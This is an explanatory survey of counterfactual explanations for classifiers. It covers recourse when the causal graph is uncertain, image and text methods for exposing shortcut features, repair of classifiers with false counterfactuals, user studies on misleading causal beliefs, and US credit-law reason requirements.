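Suppose that savings and debt vary equally and have a correlation of −0.5. Two causal models fit these data equally well. In one, saving an extra £1,000 lowers debt by £500, perhaps because people borrow less. In the other, paying off £1,000 of debt raises savings by £500. A lender looks at savings minus debt, and an applicant is £6,000 short:

| Action | If savings affect debt | If debt affects savings |
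|---|---|---|
| Save £4,000 more | approved | £2,000 short |
| Pay off £4,000 of debt | £2,000 short | approved |
| Save £3,000 more and pay off £3,000 | approved | approved |

The last action sets both features, so it doesn't matter which one affects the other. It takes £6,000 instead of the £4,000 that would be enough if we knew the direction of the effect.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) use a similar mortgage example and search systematically for such actions. Graphs that imply the same statistical independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data alone is often not enough to distinguish them. Their method has four steps.

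1. List every graph in the class. The user has to supply the class, which in practice would come from a causal discovery algorithm.
2. Fit structural equations to the data separately for each graph. Li and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which fit flexible curves and estimate how uncertain they are.
3. For a candidate action, simulate the person's new record many times under each graph. The action passes on a graph if the classifier's average score is at least 0.5 plus twice the standard deviation of the simulated scores.
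4. Search each permitted set of features for the cheapest action that passes on enough graphs, and check it with fresh simulations.

"Enough" has two versions. Worst-Case Recourse requires the action to pass on every graph. Graph-Weighted Recourse gives each graph $G$ a weight $\pi_G$, with all weights adding up to 1, and requires

$$\sum_{G\,:\,a \text{ passes on } G} \pi_G \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

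where $\varepsilon$ is the total weight of the graphs on which the action may fail.

Sometimes no action passes on every graph. If the applicant can change only her savings and the classifier uses only her debt, nothing she does will work on a graph where debt affects savings and not the other way round. In an example with 20 possible graphs, Li and colleagues could find an action for all 100 applicants when they considered 15 of the graphs, for 38 when they considered 18, and for none when they considered all 20. When they required an action to pass on graphs with only 80% of the total weight, they could find one for 95 applicants.

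#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used simulated data, so the researchers could check each action against the true model. They fitted the equations to 128 records at a time and looked for actions for 1,000 refused people in each setting. As a comparison, they ran the same search on one graph drawn at random from the candidates. Each cell shows how many people received advice and how many of them it would really have helped:

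| Setting | One random graph | Part of the weight | Every graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945, helped 557 | 925, helped 882 | 906, helped 896 |
| Chain of 10 features, 10 graphs | 683, helped 367 | 688, helped 349 | 548, helped 507 |
| Chain of 20 features, 20 graphs | 433, helped 181 | 436, helped 184 | 341, helped 251 |
| Loan, 8 graphs, savings can change directly | 924, helped 907 | 933, helped 922 | 922, helped 921 |
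| Loan, 8 graphs, savings cannot | 143, helped 121 | 202, helped 186 | 19, helped 17 |

An action had to succeed on graphs holding at least 80% of the weight in the first three settings and 50% for the loans. In the 20-feature chain, the 80% rule was no better than picking a graph at random, because an action could fail on four of the 20 graphs and the true graph was often one of them. All 436 actions chosen under this rule had passed a check on new simulations from the fitted models, but only 184 (42%) worked in the true model. Requiring success on every graph raised that share to 74% and helped more people in total, although fewer received advice.

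Among people in the 20-feature chain for whom both versions found an action, the average cost was moderately higher when every graph had to pass (2.23) than when 80% of the weight was enough (1.72).

In the loan setting, each action could raise only one feature, and one of the uncertain arrows connected income and savings. The strict version found an action for 922 applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for only 19 when they couldn't, probably because any other way to raise savings depends on an arrow whose direction is unknown. The choice of which features a person could act on therefore mattered far more than the version of the method. When the graph is uncertain, the safest features to recommend are those the classifier uses and the person can change directly.

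The weights can also do harm. In a separate test with 500 people, Li and colleagues put 80% of the weight on a wrong graph that they chose because it exaggerated the effects of actions. Compared with equal weights, this raised the number of people who received advice from 205 to 258, but reduced the number whom the advice would have helped from 162 to 38. Because they built this case to be misleading, it shows only that such harm is possible. They recommend telling people which graphs an action fails on.

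The method assumes no hidden common causes. If family wealth produces both income and savings, as in the earlier example, the true graph is not in the class. Fitting every graph also becomes impractical when many arrows are uncertain, because the number of graphs can grow exponentially. Beretta describes a general trade-off in which more detailed causal questions require stronger assumptions, many of which cannot be tested directly.

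An applicant doesn't need a causal graph if she sets every feature the classifier uses, including those she has to keep as they are. Her record will then match the explanation however the features affect one another. A nearest counterfactual is a list of actions only in this case, but following it may mean preventing changes that would have helped her.

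## Choose which attributes to change in images and text

A photograph, unlike a loan form, doesn't come with a list of features, so anyone who wants to explain an image classifier must first decide what counts as a feature. The classifier's inputs are pixel values, and a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 of them. A search for a counterfactual can flip the decision by altering many of these values very slightly. Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this can produce an adversarial example. Such an image looks unchanged or slightly noisy to a person, and it reveals nothing about the concepts the classifier relies on.

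Words mean something on their own, but they can still be poor attributes to change. Deleting "not" from a sentence can change the correct answer along with the prediction, and a classifier may rely on something that no single word contains, such as the length of a text.

For images, a generative model can supply better features to change than single pixels. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. Because the model has to rebuild each image from its code, the code must describe how the images differ. Ideally the code is disentangled, meaning that each number, or latent variable, controls one attribute, such as hair colour or smile. Changing the latent variable for hair colour and decoding the new code then gives a realistic photograph of the same person with different hair. The classifier still receives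 only pixels, so this is a change to its input, but it alters many pixels together in a way people can recognise.

### Looking past the obvious attribute

The nearest counterfactual for a smile classifier usually adds or removes a smile, so the developer learns nothing new from it. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such explanations trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. Their method, DiVE, looks for other attributes that flip the decision when changed.

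It first trains an encoder and a decoder with 128 latents on unlabelled images, using a training objective that favours latents that vary independently. It then leaves these networks unchanged. For a given image, it starts with $n$ small random changes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ to the code, one for each explanation, and decodes them into images $\tilde{x}_i = D(z + \epsilon_i)$. Gradient descent adjusts the changes to minimise

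$$\sum_i L_{\mathrm{CF}}(\epsilon_i) + \lambda \sum_i L_{\mathrm{prox}}(\epsilon_i) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{div}}(\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n).$$

The counterfactual loss is small when the classifier's output $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ is close to the target $\tilde{y}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CF}} = -\tilde{y}\log f(\tilde{x}_i) - (1 - \tilde{y})\log\bigl(1 - f(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)$$

(The formula in the paper lacks the minus signs, without which the search would move away from the target.) The proximity loss keeps the picture similar and the number of changed latents small:

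$$L_{\mathrm{prox}} = \lVert x - \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 + \gamma \lVert \epsilon_i \rVert_1$$

The diversity loss penalises explanations that change the code in similar directions:

$$L_{\mathrm{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\epsilon_i^\top \epsilon_j}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert}\right)^2}$$

Two orthogonal changes add nothing to this sum, so they count as diverse even if both are trivial. For example, several latents may affect a smile, so one explanation could open the mouth and another could lift its corners.

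#### Freezing the most influential latents

DiVE therefore measures how strongly each latent affects the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix. If $p$ is the classifier's output for the decoded image, the entry for latents $j$ and $k$ works out as

$$F_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_k}\right],$$

averaged over many images. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5, that one unit of a smile latent raises it by 0.2, and that one unit of a hair latent raises it by 0.05. The diagonal entries are then 0.16 for the smile and 0.01 for the hair. An off-diagonal entry is large when two latents affect the prediction for the same images.

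One version of DiVE sorts the latents by their diagonal entries, divides them into $n$ blocks and freezes a different block for each explanation. With four explanations, the first keeps the 32 most influential latents fixed and can change only the other 96 to flip the decision. Another version uses the off-diagonal entries to group latents that act together, and lets each explanation change only one group. If all the smile latents are in one group, only one explanation can change the smile. The groups don't overlap, so this version needs no diversity loss.

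In 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities. They counted an explanation as non-trivial if the classifier and a second network disagreed about the new image. The second network, which had learned from far more faces, stood in for a human judge. These are the results for a classifier that recognises young people:

| Method | Non-trivial explanations | Attributes changed |
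|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method | 5.1% | 3.7 |
| xGEM+, an earlier method with DiVE's network design | 18.6% | 6.9 |
| The same with more disentangled latents | 34.6% | 6.7 |
| DiVE without freezing | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, freezing blocks of latents | 43.0% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, grouping latents | 51.1% | 4.6 |

Freezing blocks made no difference here, although it helped in a broader test on 320 photographs. Grouping helped, but better-separated latents helped more, adding 16 percentage points to xGEM+'s score.

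#### Planted correlations

To check whether the explanations reveal real shortcuts, the group trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. When DiVE changed this classifier's prediction to "smiling", the second network classified 89% of the resulting faces as male. The figure was 42% for a classifier trained without the planted correlation.

The explanations revealed the bias but understated it. Only 22% of those that reached a "smiling" prediction had changed the person's apparent gender, while the group estimated that the classifier confused the two attributes by 75%. For the unbiased classifier, 10% changed gender, and the estimate was 4%. A few gender changes are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless a developer also knows how often they occur with an unbiased classifier.

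In a second test, each letter of the alphabet had its own set of fonts, so a classifier could use the font to recognise the letter. DiVE found misleading changes even when its encoder and decoder had learned from a different set of letters. The versions that used the Fisher matrix did best.

### Keeping spurious factors unchanged

Whereas DiVE avoids changing the attribute that should matter to the classifier, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, avoid changing attributes that should be irrelevant. They consider an explanation that turns "stop" into "go" by changing the shape of a traffic sign far less informative than one that changes what is on the sign.

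Their method has four steps.

1. A network splits the classifier's internal representation of an image into a causal part and a spurious part. Training rewards a strong influence of the causal part on the label, and the two parts together must reproduce the representation.
2. An auxiliary classifier $g$ learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone.
3. A search changes the image until the explained classifier predicts the target class $y'$, but it pays a penalty if $g$'s output changes.
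4. A second search, with an $L_1$ penalty, marks the region that needs to change, and an image-filling program restores the original everywhere else.

The third step minimises

$$L\bigl(F(x'), y'\bigr) + \alpha\, L_S\bigl(g(s), g(s')\bigr),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the spurious parts of the original and the new image. $F$ is the classifier preceded by a diffusion model, which removes meaningless noise.

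In the 2025 experiments on high-resolution celebrity photographs, the method flipped the smile classifier's decision in 97.9% of cases, compared with 90.0% and 77.5% for two earlier methods. It also changed slightly fewer other attributes, with an average of 2.4 versus 2.5 and 2.8. For the age classifier, it also had the highest flip rate, but it changed 5.3 other attributes, while one competing method changed 4.0.

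Cleaner images can hide what the classifier does. When Qiao and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the share of successful flips fell steadily. They concluded that many of the flips at lower values had come from spurious shortcuts, which are the flips a developer most needs to see. An earlier method made young women look old partly by adding dark patches to their chins, which Qiao and colleagues call an artefact of the correlation between beards and age in photographs of men. But if the patches helped to flip the decision, the classifier probably treats a dark chin as a sign of age, and an explanation that leaves the chin unchanged hides this.

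The split between causal and spurious factors can also be wrong. It assumes that the two are independent, but shortcuts arise because they are associated in the training data. If almost every smiling person in the data is a man, gender can't be identified as the spurious factor from the classifier's representation or the labels.

The choice depends on whether the question is about the model or the world. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts should freeze the obvious attribute. One who already knows the shortcuts and wants to see how the classifier treats the mouth itself should freeze the rest. The developer can also run the second search with and without its penalty. Flips that disappear under the penalty may depend on shortcuts, though some may disappear only because the search has become harder.

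### True and false counterfactuals

No search can determine whether an attribute should matter, so someone has to judge the result. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) calls a counterfactual true if it flips the prediction by changing a causal attribute (one that determines the correct label) and false if it does so by changing a confounding one.

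Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a smile classifier and photographs that carry a watermark, which is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. For an unsmiling face, a true counterfactual adds a smile, while a false one only makes the watermark bolder. Both change the prediction to "smiling", but a person would still label the second face "not smiling". DiVE's non-trivial explanations are false counterfactuals in this sense.

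Shortcuts are especially likely when a class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender consider an irrelevant yes-or-no attribute that each image has with probability one half. The chance that all $n$ examples of a class share the same value is

$$2^{1-n},$$

or 1 in 512 for ten examples. This seems small, but if the images vary in 10,000 such attributes, about 20 of them will match the class perfectly by chance. More examples of the other class help to expose such coincidences, but only up to a point, because a severe imbalance between the classes causes training problems of its own.

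#### Using false counterfactuals to repair a classifier

False counterfactuals also make good training data. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses them as follows.

1. Generate counterfactuals for the training images. Delzer and Bender use a search that, like DiVE, avoids attributes that earlier explanations of the same image have changed.
2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, for the correct label of each one.
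3. Discard the true counterfactuals. Add the false ones to the training data with their original labels.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged data, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose only eight of the 400 unsmiling faces in the training data have a bold watermark. Every false counterfactual that makes a faint watermark bolder adds another unsmiling face with a bold watermark, so the watermark predicts the label less well. The share of true counterfactuals also indicates progress, because it rises towards 100% as the classifier comes to agree with the teacher.

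Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others, which need someone to label which images contain the confounding attribute. In most of their tests, the attribute matched the class in 98% of images in one or both classes, and there were only 800 training images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and confounding attribute, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones:

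| Task | Shortcut | Before | With false counterfactuals | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| Cancer in tissue, shortcut in both classes | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Cancer in tissue, shortcut in one class | The same | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

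The shortcut in the follicle data occurred naturally. The counterfactual method did best in six of the nine tests. In the second cancer test, it left average accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on the worst-classified group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

These results favour the method because the teacher was another classifier, trained on balanced data that a developer with this problem wouldn't have. A human expert could take its place but would have to inspect thousands of images. Bender also helped to develop the method, so the comparison is not fully independent. The competing methods had an advantage too, because they received the correct labels for the confounding attribute. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically by grouping images according to which regions the classifier relied on, but the labels were consistently accurate only for a set of artificial squares. For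 blond hair, the images often fell into groups by background colour instead of gender.

In 2025, Hackstein and Bender found similar gains for classes with few examples. With 100 smiling faces and 1,000 others, the F1 score rose from 77.6% to 89.6%. F1 combines the share of smiling faces found with the share of "smiling" predictions that are correct. The gains shrank with more examples. There was no gain for cancer images, with 200 from the smaller class and 6,000 from the larger.

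### Changing one direction at a time

The newest of these methods, from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), works with visual foundation models, which are large networks that learn from varied images and that developers reuse for many tasks. The features it changes are directions in such a model's representation.

A single classifier direction is a poor unit of change because it can combine several attributes. In the celebrity photographs, blond hair is associated with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so a blond-hair classifier may give weight to all three. If it does, the shortest path across its boundary changes hair, gender and makeup together, just as using straight-line distance spread the change in one loan explanation over income and debt.

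Bender and colleagues instead use a dictionary of directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each intended to represent one concept. To change concept $k$, their program moves the representation $z$ to

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

and decodes it. Here $c_k$ is the amount of the concept in the image, and $c'_k$ is the largest or smallest amount seen in a set of validation images. This limit keeps the concept within its usual range, though the combination with everything else in the image may still be unusual. Because the program needs no repeated search, it produced about 14 counterfactuals a second for the celebrity photographs, while the search that Delzer and Bender used took nearly a minute for each.

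#### Ranking a whole dictionary

The same program can look for the directions a classifier uses. It first uses a linear approximation of the classifier to select promising directions and predict which edits will flip the decision. It then decodes these edits into new images and runs the real classifier on them. It counts a flip only if re-encoding the new image shows that the intended concept also moved the right way.

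This last check matters. In a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the researchers had planted a shortcut that made jets of water predict "fireboat". The water-jet direction had 444 predicted flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's decision and 92 passed the last check. Another direction, which an automatic tool named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed.

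The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier of freight and passenger cars relied partly on rail tracks. Repairing it with false counterfactuals raised average accuracy over the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error. The evidence for the size of this gain is weak, because the classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test images with tracks before the repair. For the fireboats, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of that gain came from images without a water jet, where one would expect the shortcut to cause mistakes.

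A teacher can judge a whole direction at once instead of each image, which takes much less work. This did not reduce accuracy on artificial squares, but on blond hair the improvement was about a third smaller, because the directions were less cleanly separated and one judgment had to cover all the images along each direction.

### Finding and testing cues in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes a different approach to text. Its main task is language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but this association doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses the word.

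UNMASK tests this in four steps.

1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The patterns can describe length or shared words as well as single words.
2. **Keep cues associated with a label.** The association has to be significant in one part of the data and again in another.
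3. **Screen them on counter-evidence.** These are examples that contain the cue but have a different label. For "never", they are pairs of sentences that contain the word and do not contradict each other. If the classifier answers "contradiction" more often here than for examples without the cue, the cue passes.
4. **Edit the cue out.** A language model rewrites the text without the cue, for instance by turning "She never left the house" into "She stayed in the house the whole time". The code from step 1 confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is still the same. If either check fails, the first model tries again.

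The effect of the cue is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \text{average of } \bigl[\,p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})\,\bigr]$$

A cue counts as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The screening step takes little work because it uses existing examples, but it cannot rule out other explanations. For example, texts with "never" may also tend to be longer, and the classifier may be reacting to their length. The edits test the cue more directly.

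Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method in 2026 to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020:

| Task | Classifier | Cues tested by editing or screening | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Language inference | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 each |
| Sentiment, short reviews | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Sentiment, long reviews | BERT | 8 | 0 |

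Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, though both were trained on the same data. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 10 in the data, but this cue failed the test for both classifiers.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the zeros for sentiment, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edits have to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten review will usually contain another positive word that supplies the same information, like a second salary field on a loan form. The unchanged prediction then shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on one particular word.

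The verified cues helped repair classifiers. Balancing the training data by these cues raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-classified group of toxic and harmless comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier method that relied on hand-labelled groups. On HANS, a test set designed to defeat classifiers that rely on shared words, the best repair method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. The discovery steps matter less with some repair methods. With one, a list of ten words associated with toxicity gave better results than UNMASK's cues.

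For newer systems, the evidence is limited to associations in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a recent collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and found many cues in the answers' length and formatting. They had no classifier to test on this dataset, so the results don't show whether any model uses these cues.

### When an edit changes more than its name

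An explanation labelled "with blond hair" is misleading if the edit also added makeup. The generator may have learned the two together from its training photographs, and data alone generally do not determine which latent variables are the real, separate attributes. Rodríguez and colleagues expect slight entanglement of attributes to make explanations somewhat harder to interpret, and heavy entanglement to prevent the method from finding explanations with few changes.

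Freezing can also fail because of entanglement. A model may spread one concept over several directions, so an attribute can change even when its main latent is fixed. Bender and colleagues tried to repair classifiers by deleting the spurious direction from the foundation model's representation. This removed 23% of the error on blond hair, while training on false counterfactuals removed 71%. They attribute the difference to other directions that carried the same concept.

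The name of a direction can also misrepresent what it changes. In the railway example, increasing the direction named "tracks" produced a view down a receding railway line, often with no carriage left in the picture, and many of these edits rearranged the whole scene. The check on re-encoded images had confirmed that the "tracks" value moved, but not that everything else stayed the same. Similarly, the direction named "bin" changed the body of the carriage, which is a legitimate sign of its type.

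Text edits have the same weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 accepted edits audited, and 94 had left the correct label unchanged. If the other six had changed it, and the classifier had rightly lowered its probability by 80 points for each, those six alone would lower the average by 4.8 points, which is above the 3-point threshold. A small verified effect may therefore come from faulty edits. UNMASK also removes several cues at once when they occur in the same text, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each cue. When the researchers edited the toxicity cues one at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

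A developer can check an image edit by comparing other attributes, such as hair and makeup, before and after, either by eye or with separate classifiers. If several have changed, the developer can then change each one alone. Sometimes no single change will flip the decision reliably. Bender and colleagues observed this when a classifier relied about equally on two attributes, because the unchanged one still pushed the classifier towards the original class. The two attributes then form a flip set, and the explanation should name both.

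## Report the chosen features without suggesting false causes

The explanation "With a savings account you would have got the loan" can be true of a classifier and still lead an applicant to believe that savings accounts make people repay. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people from the UK and Ireland to test whether readers draw such conclusions.

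### How explanations change people's advice

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that a friend, Tom, had asked them how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. Two, an advanced degree and working in the public or private sector, plausibly affect pay. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, frequent skiing and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from high pay. An office plant and a smart watch should be mostly unrelated to pay. The ninth factor was hours of sleep.

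Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system had used such factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

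For each factor, everyone rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. This last question tested causal belief, because advising Tom to rent a penthouse makes sense only if renting one raises people's pay.

| Groups compared | Expected link with salary | Willingness to recommend |
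|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | different (p = 0.03) | no clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Explanation and control | different (p = 0.002) | higher with explanations (p < 0.001) |
| Explanation and prediction | no clear difference (p = 0.36) | higher with explanations (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not make people think the factors were better predictors, but did make them more willing to act on those factors. This effect was not clear for the degree and the sector, which people already tended to recommend, but came from the other seven factors, most of which make poor advice.

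The effect was also small, with Tešić and Hahn reporting η² = 0.03, which means that a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. This figure fits their test result only if the test treated all 837 answers as independent, even though each person gave nine. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are probably too low, and the finding needed a replication.

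### A note about correlation

The second experiment used the same materials with 271 people, and half of each group also saw a note. The explanation group's note warned that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about these correlations and "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary". The other groups' notes were shorter. The note appeared on its own page, and a reminder followed before the questions.

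Without the note, the explanation group was again more willing than the prediction group to recommend the factors, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02). (The paper's text gives this p-value for another comparison, but its table of results gives it for this one.) With the note, the explanation group's ratings fell (p = 0.01) to about the prediction group's level. Tešić and Hahn do not report an effect size for the note.

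The correction was only partial. In this experiment, the prediction alone also made people readier to recommend the factors. The note seems to have cancelled what the explanations added, but it did not clearly change this effect of hearing that an AI system uses a factor. According to the tables in Tešić and Hahn's preprint, people who read both the explanations and the note were still readier to recommend the factors than either control group (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002).

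The researchers invented the explanations, and each named a single factor that was enough to change the prediction. Tešić and Hahn suspect that explanations with several features would influence people's causal beliefs less. They also expect the effect to be at least as strong for topics that people know less well than salaries, which would include credit scoring for most applicants. Neither experiment tested these expectations.

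### Satisfied readers are not always better informed

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give reason to doubt that a lender could detect misleading explanations by asking customers whether they found them helpful. They showed 127 people the decisions of an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Participants guessed the app's decision in 40 cases and received feedback after each one. One group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five. Another group read that he was over the limit because he drank five units, and a control group read only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

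| What people read | Correct answers | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People found the counterfactual explanations clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than the "because" explanations, but did not predict the app's decisions significantly better with them. Only the counterfactual and control groups differed significantly in how well they predicted the decisions.

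Participants were more accurate about categorical features, which here had two values each (the driver's gender, and a full or empty stomach), than about continuous ones (alcohol units, body weight and drinking time). They also improved between the two phases only on the categorical features. This improvement did not depend on which explanations people read, and Warren and colleagues do not credit it to the explanations. They suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. These results therefore don't show that a lender should write "from bad to good" instead of "from 3.4 to 4.6". An applicant who sees only the categories also can't tell how far the number has to move.

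*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments using the alcohol app and an invented app for chemical safety. (The abstract gives 731 participants, but the groups add up to 720.) In the first experiment, people again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than "because" explanations, but both kinds helped them equally to predict the apps' decisions.

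In the second, participants imagined that the data described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations. This was true when the app's verdict was favourable, but "because" explanations worked better when it was unfavourable. A loan refusal is an unfavourable verdict, so this is some evidence for telling applicants what counted against them as well as what would have changed the decision.

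In the last two experiments, the apps gave wrong decisions with wrong explanations. Participants rated the explanations about alcohol as less helpful than those about chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice the mistakes. Most loan applicants know as little about credit models as these participants knew about chemicals, so they may not notice a false explanation.

Neither group of researchers measured false causal beliefs. Drinking more does raise blood alcohol, so a reader who took the alcohol app's explanations as causal would usually have been right.

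The experiments by Tešić and Hahn remain the most direct evidence about false causes, because newer user studies mostly address other questions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares standard quality measures with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) examines whether people in smart homes and offices prefer counterfactual or causal explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examines how different kinds of counterfactual explanation affect people's understanding of a house-price model and their trust in it.

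### The power to choose what people see

A refusal letter has room for only a few features, and the lender chooses them. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify four assumptions behind such letters.

1. **Each change corresponds to a clear action.** "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the same job would also be enough for approval, the applicant would do better simply to wait.
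2. **The training data show how to compare features.** One lender's data may make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000. The two lenders may then give the same applicant different explanations.
3. **The decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life.** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to lengthen their employment record.
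4. **The model is stable, each feature always works in the same direction, and there are only two possible decisions.** In reality, lenders also set interest rates. An applicant may learn how to get an expensive loan without finding out that she could have qualified for a cheaper one.

A letter can also mislead applicants by leaving out features. An applicant who reads only that she should earn more and owe less may change jobs, unaware that the lender also counts length of employment.

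Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing the features gives a lender a new kind of power over the applicants it is supposed to inform. For example, the lender decides which interest rate the explanation should aim for and could pick the most profitable one. It could also make only true statements but name only features that are easy to change. Applicants might then think that they could have controlled the decision, even if it depended largely on race or something else they cannot change.

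A system can give people several different explanations to choose from, let them say which features they are able to change, or let them try out changes in an interactive tool. Some evidence supports giving people a choice. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the explanation with the smallest change in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers ran a follow-up study with 41 people, using realistic credit applications, and used the results to build a model of how people choose. The model predicted the preferred explanation with 84.37% accuracy.

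More information also seems to help people understand the classifier. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), gave 252 people explanations of loan refusals. Some saw exact target values, such as an income of $1,000, and others saw ranges, such as $1,000 to $1,500. Those who saw ranges understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. Whether the explanation used numbers, sentences or a picture made no significant difference to understanding. The paper also cites an earlier loan study in which people understood the system better after seeing several counterfactual explanations instead of one.

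Barocas and colleagues point out that every additional explanation reveals more of the model, so companies that fear copying or manipulation may refuse to give many. Someone using an interactive tool may stop after a few attempts and miss the best option. A lender could tailor its explanations by collecting information about an applicant's health, family and plans, but that would invade the applicant's privacy.

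Letting people choose the features has another drawback when they want to contest a decision. Any feature they mark as unchangeable, such as age, drops out of the explanations, so the lender should report those features separately from its advice.

At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

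### What the law asks for

US credit law does not require counterfactual explanations. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. As Barocas and colleagues describe the rule, a lender must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, but does not have to say how the factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

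The official commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Neither method tests what would have changed the decision, so the reasons can differ from a flip set.

Suppose a US lender requires income to exceed debt by $30,000, and applicants who barely pass average $42,000 in income and $12,000 in debt. The lender refuses someone who earns $30,000 and owes $10,000. Her income is $12,000 worse than the average, but her debt is $2,000 better. Under the first method, income is the only principal reason, although paying off her debt would also have got her the loan.

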